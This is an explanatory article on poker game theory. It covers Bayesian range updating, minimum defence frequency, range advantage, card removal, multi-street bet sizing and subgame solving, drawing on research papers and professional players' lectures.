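*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) proves that in games like chess, where players can see everything, it is safe to take each move from a different equilibrium strategy, provided that every strategy used is optimal from every position. The proof does not apply to games with hidden information, and the paper gives a very small game as a counterexample. The first player secretly picks heads or tails. A coin then lands in public view, and the second player also picks heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ.

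The second player is safe as long as they pick heads half the time overall. They could pick heads after one result of the public coin and tails after the other, or choose at random after both. But if they follow one plan after the first result and the other plan after the second, they can end up picking heads three quarters of the time. A first player who always picks heads then wins an average of 1/2 per round.

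Šustr and colleagues showed that a computer program, Online Outcome Sampling, can make the same mistake. It recalculates its strategy during play and concentrates on the situation it has reached, so it can approach a different equilibrium in each situation. In the coin game, the individual calculations produced strategies with an exploitability of about 0.001. Combining the parts that the program would actually use produced a strategy with an exploitability of 0.17, even after a million iterations.

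They repeated the experiment with Kuhn's game, starting the calculations for the Jack, Queen and King from three different equilibria. The combined strategy was again more exploitable than any of the individual ones. With exact equilibria, such a combination could take the Jack from a = 0, the Queen from a = 1/6 and the King from a = 1/3. The first player then bets every King and no Jacks, and calls with half of the Queens. The second player's best reply is to fold the Queen to every bet and bluff with every Jack, and the first player again loses an average of 1/6 per hand.

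## How earlier bets and cards decide which hands are left

In Kuhn's game, a first player who bets every King has none left to call with after a check, so they have to call more often with Queens. Hold'em works the same way, but with 1,326 starting hands and four rounds of betting. To know how often to call with a hand on the river, a player has to work out which hands could have reached that point after the earlier bets and cards.

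### Updating a range

A range changes when a player acts or a card becomes visible. An action multiplies the weight of each hand in the player's range by the probability that the player, following their strategy, would take that action with that hand. A visible card reduces the weight of every hand containing it to zero. Dividing each weight by the total then gives the probability of each hand. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

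Suppose an opponent's range before the flop consists of a pair of nines (six combinations of suits) and ace-king (sixteen). The flop is ace, nine, four, which leaves three combinations of nines and twelve of ace-king. The opponent then checks, as they would with a third of the nines and three quarters of the ace-kings. Multiplying the combinations by these frequencies gives weights of 1 and 9, so the share of nines has fallen from 27% before the flop to 20% after it and 10% after the check. For a player who holds an ace, only eight combinations of ace-king are possible, so the weights are 1 and 6 and the share of nines is 14%.

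Over a whole hand, the weight of an opposing hand h is proportional to

c(h) × σ(a₁ | h) × σ(a₂ | h) × … × σ(aₙ | h),

where c(h) is 1 if h is still possible and 0 if it isn't, and σ(aᵢ | h) is the probability that the opponent's strategy takes the i-th action with h, given the cards and bets up to then. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) derives this product and shows why the player's own action probabilities drop out of it. The player can't see the opponent's cards, so those probabilities are the same for every hand the opponent might hold. Because the formula is a product, one action that the strategy never takes with a hand removes it for the rest of the deal, however well the hand fits the later bets.

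Players have to track their own range in the same way, because a good opponent can't see their cards and responds to every hand they might hold. The research group Facebook AI points out that the value of a bluff depends on how often the player makes the same bet with strong hands, whereas a good chess move is good however often a player makes it. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) built both kinds of update into *DeepStack*, a program that beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em.

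The two ranges also limit each other, since the players cannot both hold the same card. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, first compute each player's range separately. They then multiply the weights for every pair of hands and set the result to zero if the two hands share a card.

In one of their examples, the program holds a ten and an eight. It raises before the flop, the opponent re-raises, and the program calls. Both players check the flop. On the turn, the program makes a small bet and the opponent calls. The final board is jack, six, two, king, queen, so the program doesn't even have a pair. Its hand still beats about a quarter of all possible opposing hands. But it never wins against the range the program computes for this opponent, because the opponent's computed strategy never plays a worse hand this way. If the opponent held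 the ten and eight instead, that hand would win about 34% of the time against the program's range.

### From 310 combinations to 102

In *Game Theory for Humans*, a 2015 lecture at MIT, former professional player Hawrilenko tracks his own range through a tournament hand. He raised before the flop with two aces, and one strong opponent called. The flop was king, jack, eight, and the opponent called a bet of 75,000. The turn was a five, and the opponent called 205,000. The river was a second king, and the opponent then bet 1,080,000 into a pot of 720,000.

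By pot odds, a call breaks even if the aces win 37.5% of the time. To use that figure, Hawrilenko would have to guess how often the opponent is bluffing. He counts the hands that he could hold himself instead:

| Stage | Combinations left | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise before the flop | 310 | Hands he would not have raised |
| Flop: king, jack, eight | 263 | Hands containing those three cards |
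| Bet of 75,000 | 160 | Sixes, sevens, nines, tens, ace-queen, ace-ten, suited aces and some suited hands |
| Turn: five | 156 | Hands containing that five |
| Bet of 205,000 | 120 | Twos, threes, fours, jack-ten, jack-nine and six-five |
| River: king | 102 | Hands containing that king |

Of the 102 combinations that remain, 24 are straight draws that missed, and Hawrilenko assumes that they lose even to a bluff. The other 78 beat a bluff. From strongest to weakest, they are:

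| Hand | Combinations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Full house or four kings | 16 | 16 |
| Ace-king | 8 | 24 |
| King-queen | 8 | 32 |
| King-ten | 8 | 40 |
| King-nine suited | 2 | 42 |
| Two aces | 6 | 48 |
| Two queens | 6 | 54 |
| Ace-jack | 12 | 66 |
| Queen-jack | 12 | 78 |

The minimum defence frequency (MDF) for this bet is 720,000 / 1,800,000, or 40%. Hawrilenko's slide gives the right percentage but misprints the formula 1 / (1 + 1.5) as 1.5 / (1 + 1.5), which equals 60%.

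Forty percent of the 78 combinations is about 31, which covers everything down to ace-king and seven of the eight king-queens. The aces rank 43rd to 48th, so Hawrilenko should fold them. He should also fold king-ten, which makes three kings.

Taking 40% of the 78 combinations instead of all 102 corrects for what a bluffer gives up by betting. If the opponent's bluffing hand would beat the 24 missed draws after a check, it already wins 24/102 of the pot on average without betting. Under the formula for a bluffing hand that can win by checking, Hawrilenko then needs to call with exactly 40% of the other 78. Without the correction, he would need to call with about 41 combinations, and the aces would still not be among them.

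### The same aces after different bets

Hawrilenko then imagines different earlier play but keeps the river the same. He first supposes that he had also bet jack-ten and suited jack-nine on the turn instead of checking them. Then he adds weaker jacks that he would have had to raise before the flop and bet on both later streets.

| Hands added to the range | Combinations that beat a bluff | Calls needed (40%) | What to do with the aces |
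|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 31 | Fold |
| Jack-ten, suited jack-nine | 93 | 37 | Fold |
| Also offsuit jack-nine and jack-eight, suited jack-seven | 117 | 47 | Call with about five of the six |

The board, the bet and the pot odds are the same in every row, and the aces always rank 43rd to 48th because the extra hands are all weaker. The more of them there are, the more hands Hawrilenko needs to call with, until the cutoff for calling reaches the aces.

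The added jacks don't make the aces more likely to win. If this opponent bluffs more than 37.5% of the time, calling with aces is profitable in all three ranges. Hawrilenko uses the count to decide how often to call so that the opponent can't profit from bluffing.

The wider range isn't necessarily better, since weak jacks may lose money on the earlier streets. But Hawrilenko sees having to fold three kings as a sign that something may have gone wrong before the river. His rule of thumb is that players who would bet a hand for value should want a range in which they don't have to fold it.

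He also warns against using different bet sizes for different hands without a good reason. A player who raises half of the 310 combinations to one amount and half to another starts with only about 155 in each range, and later bets quickly shrink both.

Hawrilenko estimated all of this by hand, without solving the game. He chose the ranges by judgement and admits that some of the choices may be wrong. He either keeps a combination in full or drops it, while an equilibrium strategy would often bet the same hand only part of the time. He also makes a mistake in the lecture when he checks whether he has enough bluffs on the turn. He assumes a bet of 40% of the pot and gets a target of 27, close to the 24 draws in his range, but the actual bet was about two thirds of the pot, for which his formula gives 38. Adding more draws would not change the decision with the aces, because the number of combinations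 that beat a bluff would still be 78.

### When one range is stronger

Hawrilenko's method ignores the opponent's range, which is reasonable only if the two ranges are about equally strong. He gives the example of a ten-player table, where a player who raises from the first seat has a much stronger range than the big blind who calls.

Ganzfried and Chiswick studied how unequal ranges affect calling. In their game, each player receives a card from 1 to 10 and the higher card wins. The first player can check or bet. The second player can call or fold after a bet, and can bet after a check. Nobody can raise. For each of 100,000 games, Ganzfried and Chiswick chose both players' ranges at random, solved for an equilibrium and recorded how often the second player called a bet.

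They define the first player's range advantage, RA, as that player's equity:

RA = P(first player's card is higher) + ½ × P(the cards are equal).

A value of 0.5 means that the ranges are equally strong on average, and a value of 1 means that the first player always has the higher card. Ganzfried and Chiswick then tested how well different rules predict the equilibrium calling rate against a pot-sized bet. They report the mean squared error, and its square root gives a typical error in percentage points:

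| Predicted calling rate | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| MDF: 0.5 | 0.0067 | 8.2 points |
| Best constant: 0.466 | 0.0055 | 7.4 points |
| 0.688 − 0.446 RA | 0.0024 | 4.9 points |
| 0.275 + 1.316 RA − 1.760 RA² | 0.0012 | 3.4 points |

Adding range advantage removes most of the error. Ganzfried and Chiswick also solved 100,000 games for each of three bet sizes (half the pot, three quarters of it and the full pot) and looked for a rule that people could remember. They recommend calling with a share of the range equal to

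min(MDF, MDF − 0.5 RA + 0.25).

A player using this rule starts from the MDF and subtracts half of any amount by which the bettor's range advantage exceeds 0.5. Across the three bet sizes, the typical error is 5.7 points, compared with 9.3 for the MDF alone.

The rule is much less accurate when the bettor has a large advantage. Ganzfried and Chiswick give the example of a pot-sized bet and an RA of 0.8, where the rule recommends calling 35% of the time but their quadratic formula gives 20%. When the bettor always has the better card, the rule still recommends calling 25% of the time, although every call loses. They tested a version that switches to 1 − RA when RA is above 0.75. It fixes both cases, but they preferred a single formula.

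Range advantage is also an average, and ranges with the same average can require very different responses. In Basic Endgame, range advantage equals w, the probability that the bettor has a winner, and the caller should never call a pot-sized bet when w is above two thirds. At w = 0.7, the simple rule recommends calling 40% of the time. With a pot of 100, each of those calls loses 10 on average.

The table measures errors in calling frequency, not how much money a rule would lose. Some of these errors may lose no money, because if the first player never bets at equilibrium, many calling rates are equally good and the solver reports just one of them. The ranges are also random, while real ranges come from earlier play.

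### Which hands to bluff with

The earlier bets also affect how often a player should bluff, and with which hands. In *GTO Gone Wrong*, the professional player Galfond (2024) compares two hands with the same final board of ten, nine, six, two, jack. In both, the big blind calls a raise before the flop and checks on the river.

If both players checked the flop and the turn, the opponent may have nothing, so the player should bluff with the worst hands, as in von Neumann's game. But the player can bluff with only a few hands, because they would already have bet most of their strong ones. Galfond estimates that in theory about 23% of the player's range is strong enough to bet for value. With a bet of three quarters of the pot, bluffs should make up 30% of all bets, so the player can bluff with about 10% of the range.

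Many players bet too many of their good hands on the flop and turn, and reach the river with perhaps 10% of their range worth a value bet. They can then bluff with only about 4%. Galfond describes a player who sees many possible straights on the board and bluffs with every hand that is ace-high or worse. Those hands make up about 35% of the player's range, so 78% of the bets are bluffs. The opponent should call with anything that beats a bluff.

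In the second hand, the player bet three quarters of the pot on the flop, the opponent called, and both checked the turn. The opponent now almost always has at least a pair of sixes, so queen-high and a pair of fives both lose at showdown. The very worst hands are no longer the best ones to bluff with, since slightly better hands would also lose at showdown and so give up nothing by bluffing. Galfond recommends bluffing with ace-queen and checking seven-five because of which cards each hand makes unavailable to the opponent.

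### Card removal

Three holdings make a straight on Galfond's board: king-queen, queen-eight and eight-seven. When a player holds a queen, an opponent is less likely to have either of the first two. Players call this effect card removal and call the queen a blocker.

In the stud hand behind Basic Endgame, the bettor needs a hidden four or nine for a straight. The hand shows how a blocker can make one of two equally strong bluff-catchers a better call. Basic Endgame leaves out the caller's hidden card, but Ferguson and Ferguson also solve a version in which that card provides information. They simplify this version too, by assuming that the bettor's hidden card comes last.

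For a pot-sized bet, the bettor should bluff with 4/35 of the losing cards. The caller can see every card except the other 43, one of which is the bettor's:

| Caller's hidden card | Cards that make a straight | Losing cards | Average number of bluffs | Chance that a call wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A four or a nine | 7 | 36 | 4.1 | 37% |
| Anything else | 8 | 35 | 4 | 33⅓% |

A call breaks even if it wins one time in three. A caller with a four or a nine should therefore always call, which earns about 11 on average in a pot of 100. With any other card, calling and folding are equally good, and the caller should fold 43 times in 70 (61%). The caller's hidden four helps because it is one of the eight cards the bettor needs, even though it doesn't improve the caller's own hand.

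The caller still calls half of all bluffs when averaged over both kinds of hidden card, as the MDF requires. But when the bettor has a straight, the caller calls only about 49% of the time. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that the bettor could detect the caller's use of the extra information only from this small drop in calls against winning hands.

Card removal also matters in Hawrilenko's hand. A good blocker for a call removes many value bets and few bluffs. If he has two aces, two kings are still unseen, and the opponent can have king-queen in eight ways. If he has king-ten, only one king is unseen, and the opponent can have king-queen in four ways. This makes king-ten a better hand to call with, apart from its strength. The ten makes calling worse, though, because it removes some of the missed draws that the opponent might be bluffing with. Queen-ten, for example, falls from sixteen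 combinations to twelve.

Blockers matter most for very large bets, which an opponent calls with only a few hands. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes a mistake by Claudico, a program Ganzfried helped build, which lost an 80,000-hand match to four professionals. With three spades on the board, Claudico held a weak hand with no spade and bluffed about 19,000 into a pot of 1,700. A bluff of that size has to work about 92% of the time to break even.

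Ganzfried illustrates the problem with a board of the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts. On this board, the three and two of clubs are as weak a hand as the three of spades and two of clubs. But an opponent could have 45 possible flushes against the first hand and 36 against the second, because holding the three of spades leaves nine spades unseen instead of ten.

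Suppose the opponent calls only with a flush and has one 10% of the time when the bettor holds no spade. At Claudico's bet size, a bluff without a spade loses 370 on average. If all flushes are equally likely, holding the three of spades cuts the chance of a call to about 8.2%, and the bluff roughly breaks even.

Claudico couldn't make this distinction because it grouped river hands by equity to save computing time. Both hands had almost no equity, so the program played them identically. The team removed the largest bets partway through the match. One of the professionals later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' own analysis, those bets had been making money anyway.

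Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, measured how much a program loses by grouping hands this way. On the river in no-limit hold'em, sorting hands into 50 groups by equity gave strategies an average exploitability of 0.33% of the pot. Sorting them by their estimated value at several points in the betting reduced this to 0.24%. Li and Huang attribute the improvement to blockers, such as the ace of hearts on a board with three hearts. A player holding that card may have only ace-high, but the opponent can't have the best flush. The reduction is about a quarter of the exploitability but less than a thousandth of the pot, so equity alone provides most of the information a program needs about a river hand.

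## Bets still to come: why an early call cannot be priced by the pot

A call on the river ends the hand, but a call on the flop or turn leads to another decision, often against a larger bet. Tipton explains in *Expert Heads Up No Limit Hold’Em Volume 2* that a player can decide by comparing pot odds with equity only if no betting follows the call. Equity is the share of the pot a hand would win on average if the remaining cards were dealt with no more betting.

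The value of a call depends on later play. The caller's hand can improve and win further bets, or a hand the opponent is bluffing with can improve and win more from the caller. Even if no card changes which hand is better, the opponent can bet again, and the caller still won't know whether it's a bluff.

### A second bet

Ferguson and Ferguson extend Basic Endgame to several betting rounds, which isolates the effect of further betting. As before, the bettor has a sure winner with probability w and otherwise a sure loser. No later card changes this, but after a bet is called, the bettor can now bet again or give up by checking.

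With two rounds, let P be the pot at the start and b₁ and b₂ the two bets. Write r for each bet as a fraction of the pot that includes it:

r₁ = b₁ / (P + b₁) and r₂ = b₂ / (P + 2b₁ + b₂).

The second round is an ordinary Basic Endgame, so the caller folds with probability r₂, and a bettor with a losing hand gains nothing on average by bluffing again. A first-round bluff must therefore break even on the first bet alone, so the caller folds to it with probability r₁. In this game, the caller continues at the minimum defence frequency (MDF) in both rounds.

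The bettor's strategy comes from working backwards. Suppose the bettor has W winners. By the one-bet solution, the second bet needs r₂ bluffs for every winner, so W(1 + r₂) hands bet twice. Calling and folding to that bet are both worth zero. A player who calls the first bet therefore loses b₁ on average whenever a second bet follows, and wins P + b₁ whenever the bettor gives up. If G bluffs give up after the first bet, the first call breaks even when

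G(P + b₁) = W(1 + r₂)b₁, so G = r₁W(1 + r₂).

A bluff that will bet again costs the first caller as much as a winner does. So the bettor balances the hands that will bet again, both winners and bluffs, against those that will give up. In total, W(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) hands make the first bet.

Each further round adds another factor of the same kind. With n rounds, the bettor has enough losers for this as long as w is no greater than

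w₀ = 1 / [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + rₙ)].

When w is above w₀, the bettor should make the first bet with every hand and the caller should fold. When w is below w₀, folding to the first bet is as good as anything else the caller can do, so the bettor wins an average of Pw/w₀, which is the pot multiplied by the share of hands the bettor bets.

### Three pot-sized bets

In Ferguson and Ferguson's example, the pot is $20 and the players have $260 and $330 left. Only the smaller stack matters, because neither player can win more than $260 from the other. If the pot is scaled up to 100, the smaller stack becomes 1,300, which is exactly enough for three pot-sized bets of 100, 300 and 900.

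Each r is 1/2, so w₀ is 8/27. Suppose w is 1/4. In 32 deals, the bettor has 8 winners and 24 losers, and should play them as follows:

| Bet | Pot before the bet | Winners | Bluffs | Hands the caller beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| 300 | 300 | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| 900 | 900 | 8 | 4 | 33% |

By pot odds, the caller must win one time in three to break even on each bet. At the first bet, the caller beats 19 of 27 hands. If the betting ended there, a call would earn (19 × 200 − 8 × 100) / 27 ≈ 111 on average.

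But the call is worth exactly zero. In 9 of the 27 cases, the bettor gives up and the caller gains 200. In the other 18, the bettor bets again and the caller loses 100 on average, whether they fold or call.

A player who always called the first bet because of the pot odds would be easy to exploit, even if they folded half the time to each later bet. The bettor could stop bluffing and win an average of 575 with each winning hand, or 144 per deal. A player who folded to every first bet would give up only the 100 in the pot per deal, and one using the equilibrium strategy would give up 84.

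The one-bet rule also gives the bettor too few bluffs. It allows one bluff for every two winning hands after a pot-sized bet, so the bettor would start with 4 bluffs instead of 19. If the bettor then kept betting all 4 to the end, every first call would lose 100 on average. The caller should therefore fold at once, and the bettor would take the pot in only 12 deals out of 32 instead of the equivalent of 27.

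The bettor bluffs with a smaller share of the remaining losers at each bet. He bluffs with 19 of the 24 losers at first, then continues with 10 of those 19 and finally with 4 of those 10. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that only the first rate depends on w. A bettor who rarely has a winner makes fewer first bluffs but continues the same proportion of them.

The equilibrium caller calls each bet half the time, so a winning hand reaches a showdown in only one of every eight deals on average. It wins 1,400 at showdown, including the original pot, and these showdowns account for just over half of its average winnings of 337.5.

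The extra rounds also lower w₀, the share of winners at which the caller should stop defending. For pot-sized bets, it is 67% with one bet to come, 44% with two and 30% with three. Suppose the bettor has 8 winners and 16 losers, with three bets to come, and makes the first bet with all 24 hands. The caller should always fold, even though it has the better hand two times in three and the pot odds require it to win only one time in three. If the bettor again continues with 8 winners and 10 bluffs, a call gains 200 in the 6 cases where the bettor gives up and loses 100 on average in the other 18, for an average loss of 25.

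### Dividing the stack

In no-limit hold'em, the bettor also chooses how much of the stack to bet on each street. With two bets, the bettor earns most by making (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) as large as possible. Let Q₀ be the pot at the start, Q₁ the pot after the first bet and call, and Q₂ the pot once both players are all-in. Then

(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) = 4Q₁Q₂ / [(Q₀ + Q₁)(Q₁ + Q₂)].

Q₀ and Q₂ are fixed, so the bettor can choose only Q₁. Turning the fraction over and multiplying out leaves one part that varies, Q₁ + Q₀Q₂/Q₁. This is smallest when Q₁ = √(Q₀Q₂), which means that the pot should grow by the same factor on each street. If a is half the starting pot and B is the stack, the best first bet is

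b₁ = √(aB + a²) − a.

For a pot of 100 and a stack of 400, b₁ = √(50 × 400 + 50²) − 50 = 100. The pot grows from 100 to 300 and then to 900, and both bets are the size of the pot. The bettor's average take changes little near the best split. With w = 40%:

| First bet | Second bet | Bettor's average take |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 87.3 |
| 100 | 300 | 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 85.7 |
| 300 | 100 | 78.8 |
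| 400 | None | 72 |

Tipton calls this way of sizing bets geometric pot growth. With n bets, each should be the same fraction of the pot:

½ × [(final pot / starting pot)^(1/n) − 1].

If the smaller stack in Ferguson and Ferguson's example were $70 instead of $260, the pot could grow from $20 to $160, a factor of eight. Three bets should then each double the pot, so each should be half the pot ($10, $20 and $40), whatever the value of w.

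More bets help the bettor even if the total stays the same. With a pot of 100 and a stack of 1,300 again, and w = 15%, the bettor would take 15 on average if there were no betting.

| Number of bets | Size of each bet | Bettor's average take | Caller should always fold if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 times the pot | 28.9 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.1 times the pot | 42.2 | 36% |
| 3 | The pot | 50.6 | 30% |
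| No limit on the number | Tiny | 77.9 | 19% |

A single bet can never double the bettor's share of the pot, however large the bet, because r is always less than 1. Each extra bet allows almost another doubling. The last row is a limiting case in which the bettor keeps adding tiny amounts to the pot. In that game, a bluffer always stops betting before the whole stack is in, and the caller stays to the end 19% of the time.

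Hold'em has three betting rounds once the flop is dealt, so a player who wants to bet a large stack by the end usually does best to start early. But the calculation assumes that the best hand stays best. If the next card could give the opponent the better hand, the bettor also has to consider how large a bet the opponent should have to call to see it.

### Implied odds and the hands that earn them

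A player drawing to a strong hand can sometimes call a bet that pot odds rule out, because the hand will win more money later if the right card comes. Implied odds are pot odds adjusted to include these later winnings.

Suppose the pot is 100 on the turn and the opponent bets 50. The caller has two hearts, with two more on the board, and will win only by making a flush. Nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts, so the flush comes 19.6% of the time. By pot odds, a call must win 25% of the time to break even, so with no more betting it would lose about 11 on average.

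To break even, the caller has to win an average of 56 more whenever a heart comes. The pot is 200 after the call. If the caller bets 200 with the flush and the opponent calls half the time, the caller wins an extra 100 on average with the flush, so the turn call gains about 9 instead of losing 11.

But the opponent can see the heart too. If the caller would have called the turn only with flush draws, every hand in the caller's range is now a flush, so the opponent should fold to any bet and the caller doesn't win the extra 100. For a pot-sized bet to get called half the time, flushes can make up at most two thirds of the caller's range, as in Basic Endgame, and the rest must be hands the caller can bluff with. So whether the flush draw can profitably call the turn depends on which other hands the player would call with.

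The same problem arises for a player who raises with every flush draw on the flop. If that player only calls, they can't have a flush when the next heart comes, so the opponent can bet aggressively without fear of one. Tipton uses this argument to explain why a player may need to raise with some flush draws and call with others. At equilibrium, the two actions must then have the same value. But Tipton rarely uses this condition to calculate strategies, because each value depends on how often the draw comes in and on how the opponent would bet, call and fold on later streets in either case.

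Implied odds matter less when stacks are short, since there is less left to win. They also don't justify calling with a very unlikely draw. Tipton recommends folding a five and a four on a flop of ace, queen, nine, because the hand makes a straight only if a two and a three both follow, which happens about 1.5% of the time.

### Why middling hands win less than their equity

Further betting usually hurts a player with a middling hand. Even if the hand beats the opponent's bluffs, the player has to pay to find out whether a bet is a bluff, and may fold when ahead or call when behind. Players use the term "reverse implied odds" when they lower their estimate of a hand's value to allow for this.

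Tipton replaces equity with a capture factor, the average share of the current pot that a hand wins once later play is taken into account. In the example with three pot-sized bets, the pot is 300 after the first call. The caller has 70% equity but captures an average of only 100, or 33% of the pot. This is just enough to break even, so the call is worth zero. The bettor's winning hands capture an average of 675 each, or 225% of the pot, because they also win later bets.

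The difference can be large before the flop. In heads-up play, the smallest raise by the small blind is to two big blinds. The big blind then pays one more to win three, and needs to win 25% of the pot on average to break even. Tipton says that if later betting didn't matter, the big blind could continue with every hand against almost any raising range. Many of those hands have enough equity, but would win too little of the pot once betting continued after the flop.

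A small bet can get a middling hand to showdown more cheaply. In Tipton's example, the stacks equal the pot on the river. Under certain assumptions about the ranges, an opponent should call an all-in bet half the time and, after a check, bet all-in half the time. If these rates differed, the first player would play all of their strongest hands whichever way got more money in.

If the first player instead bets a fifth of the pot, the opponent should fold one time in six and otherwise call or go all-in equally often. A strong hand still wins an average of half a pot in further bets:

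5/12 × 1 + 5/12 × 1/5 = 1/2.

A middling hand now faces an all-in bet 42% of the time instead of 50%, and a worse hand may call the small bet. The first player also has to make this small bet with some strong hands and bluffs, because the opponent would raise much more often if the first player made it only with middling hands.

A player with a strong hand can also check to profit from an opponent's later bet. Ferguson and Ferguson's game doesn't allow this because a check ends the betting. Ganzfried and Chiswick report an equilibrium of their ten-card game, with every card equally likely, in which the first player always checks a 10 to let the second player bet. The first player always bets a 9 and bluffs with a 2 half the time.

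### The minimum defence frequency before the river

The MDF formula assumes that a bluff has no chance of winning if the opponent calls. In Ferguson and Ferguson's multi-round game, the formula works even on the early streets because a losing hand can never improve and gains nothing on average from bluffing again. On a real flop, most weak hands can still win after a call, either by improving or because the opponent folds to a later bet.

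As on the river, let v be the average amount that the bluffing hand would win by checking. Let u be its average result after a bet and a call, including the cost of the bet. The bettor is indifferent when (1 − c)P + cu = v, so the caller should continue with probability

c = (P − v) / (P − u).

For a hopeless bluff, v is 0 and u is −b, which gives the MDF. For other hands, both numbers depend on later play.

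Ferguson and Ferguson solve a model in which the bettor can make just one bet, but cards are still to come. A weak hand wins with probability p if it gets to a showdown, so v = pP and u = p(P + 2b) − b. For a pot-sized bet, the caller should then continue at these rates:

| Bluff's chance of winning | Calling rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 57% |
| One third | 67% |

The caller has to call more often than the MDF because a bluff loses less when it can still win. As p approaches one half, the calling rate approaches 100%. (In their two-hand example, Ferguson and Ferguson mistakenly label the fold rate as the calling rate, but their general solution has the two the right way round.)

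The bettor can also bluff more. If the bluffs win 20% of the time and the other bets always win, the bettor should make five bluffs for every seven other bets, so bluffs make up 42% of bets instead of 33%. The caller is ahead of 42% of the bettor's hands but wins only a third of the time once the last card is dealt. Pot odds give the right answer here because no betting follows the call.

The bettor may have no reason to bluff if their stronger hand is also vulnerable. Suppose it wins only 60% of the time. The caller then wins 40% of the time even if the bettor never bluffs, so the caller should call every pot-sized bet. The bettor still gains by betting the stronger hand but should check the weaker one.

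Later betting changes these calling rates again. Suppose a bluff has a 20% chance of improving on the river, and the opponent calls a pot-sized river bet half the time when it does. With a pot of 100 and a bet of 100 on the turn, checking is worth 0.2 × 150 = 30, while betting and getting called is worth 0.2 × 450 − 100 = −10. The opponent should therefore call the turn bet 70/110 = 64% of the time, compared with 57% if there were no river betting.

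For other hands, the required rate is below the MDF. A small pair might win 30% of the time against the opponent's whole range but only 10% of the time after a call, because the opponent folds most of the hands the pair beats. With the same pot and bet and no later betting, v is 30 and u is −70, so the opponent needs to continue only 70/170 = 41% of the time to stop the pair from gaining by betting.

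A caller doesn't have to make betting unprofitable for every weak hand. If the bettor has only a few good draws, those draws can bet every time at a profit without giving the caller a reason to call more. The calling rate then depends on the next-best hands to bluff with, and therefore on the bettor's whole range.

The professional gambler Steve Zolotow writes in Card Player's *Blockers For Beginners* that the MDF is extremely difficult to calculate when more cards and bets are to come. Tipton writes that a good betting strategy on the river can make many middling hands indifferent between calling and folding, but on the flop, perhaps only one of the caller's hands is exactly indifferent. Two hands that are equally strong on the flop can improve with different cards and face different bets afterwards, so one may be a clear call and the other a clear fold at the same price.

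## Branches not taken: why a situation cannot be solved on its own

A player who knows both ranges and allows for every later bet may still not know how often to call. The right rate also depends on what the opponent could have won by taking a different branch earlier in the game. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, isolate this effect in a small game called Coin Toss.

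### Coin Toss

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees which. The owner can sell the coin or play it. Selling a heads coin earns 0.50 on average, while selling a tails coin costs 0.50. If the owner plays the coin, the other player guesses how it landed. The owner loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

The table shows why the selling prices matter even though the guesser acts only when the owner has decided not to sell. The last column assumes that the owner sells a coin whenever selling earns more than playing.

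| How often the guesser says heads | Owner's result from playing heads | Owner's result from playing tails | Owner's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −1 | +1 | 0.75 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A quarter of the time | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Never | +1 | −1 | 0.25 |

The guesser should say heads a quarter of the time. The owner can average zero by selling every coin, so the guesser can't do better than break even. At any other rate, the guesser's average loss per round is the difference between that rate and 25%. For example, a guesser who says heads 40% of the time loses 0.15 per round.

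The owner already earns 0.50 by selling a heads coin, so the guesser loses nothing by letting the owner earn 0.50 from playing it. The guesser can then say tails often enough to make playing a tails coin as bad for the owner as selling it.

If the prices are swapped, so that selling a heads coin loses 0.50 and selling a tails coin earns 0.50, the guesser should say heads 75% of the time. In general, if selling earns s with heads and loses s with tails, the guesser should say heads with probability (1 − s)/2. The rules and payoffs after the owner plays the coin stay the same in every case.

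### What the bettor could have won by checking

A subgame is the part of a game that follows a given public history. In poker, it starts from a particular sequence of bets and shared cards and includes every private hand that either player could still hold. The guess in Coin Toss is a subgame, and its solution depends on a price outside the subgame.

In a poker version, checking replaces selling and betting replaces playing. On the river, the more the bettor's best bluffing hand could win by checking, the less often the opponent needs to call. If the pot and the bet are both 100 and that hand would win an average of 20 when both players check, the opponent should call 40% of the time.

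But if the opponent starts betting after every check, the weak hand always has to fold, so checking it earns nothing and the opponent's calling rate rises to 50%. A player who bets more often after a check therefore also has to call more often when facing a bet, even though the pot odds haven't changed.

How often a player calls bets also affects how they should play after a check, because the opponent will check more weak hands against a player who calls more often. Drawing on his experience as a professional, Phil Galfond also observes in *Why I'm More Exploitable Than You* that the decisions at each point in a hand affect those before and after it.

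### Why a correct range is not enough

Ganzfried and Sandholm prove that working out both players' ranges from the earlier betting and then solving the rest of the hand can fail, even if the ranges are exactly right.

One example is rock-paper-scissors played in turn. The first player chooses a throw and keeps it hidden, and then the second player chooses. In equilibrium, the first player chooses each throw a third of the time. Every reply to that strategy averages zero, so a program that solves only the second player's decision could correctly report that always throwing rock is optimal. But a first player who notices can switch to paper and win every round.

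Mixing parts of different equilibria caused similar trouble in Kuhn's game, but rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium. Schmid explains the problem by valuing each of the first player's throws separately. Rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0 against the equilibrium reply, but 0, 1 and −1 against a second player who always throws rock. The average over the equilibrium range is still 0, so the calculation gives the same result for both replies. The first player could exploit the second by choosing paper more often, but the calculation excludes this because it treats the first player's range as fixed.

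Knowing the equilibrium value of every position doesn't solve the problem either. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* illustrates this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. All three throws are worth 0 to the first player at equilibrium, so the first player couldn't tell from those values alone that always throwing rock is a mistake. But in games where players can see everything, such values are enough to reconstruct an equilibrium.

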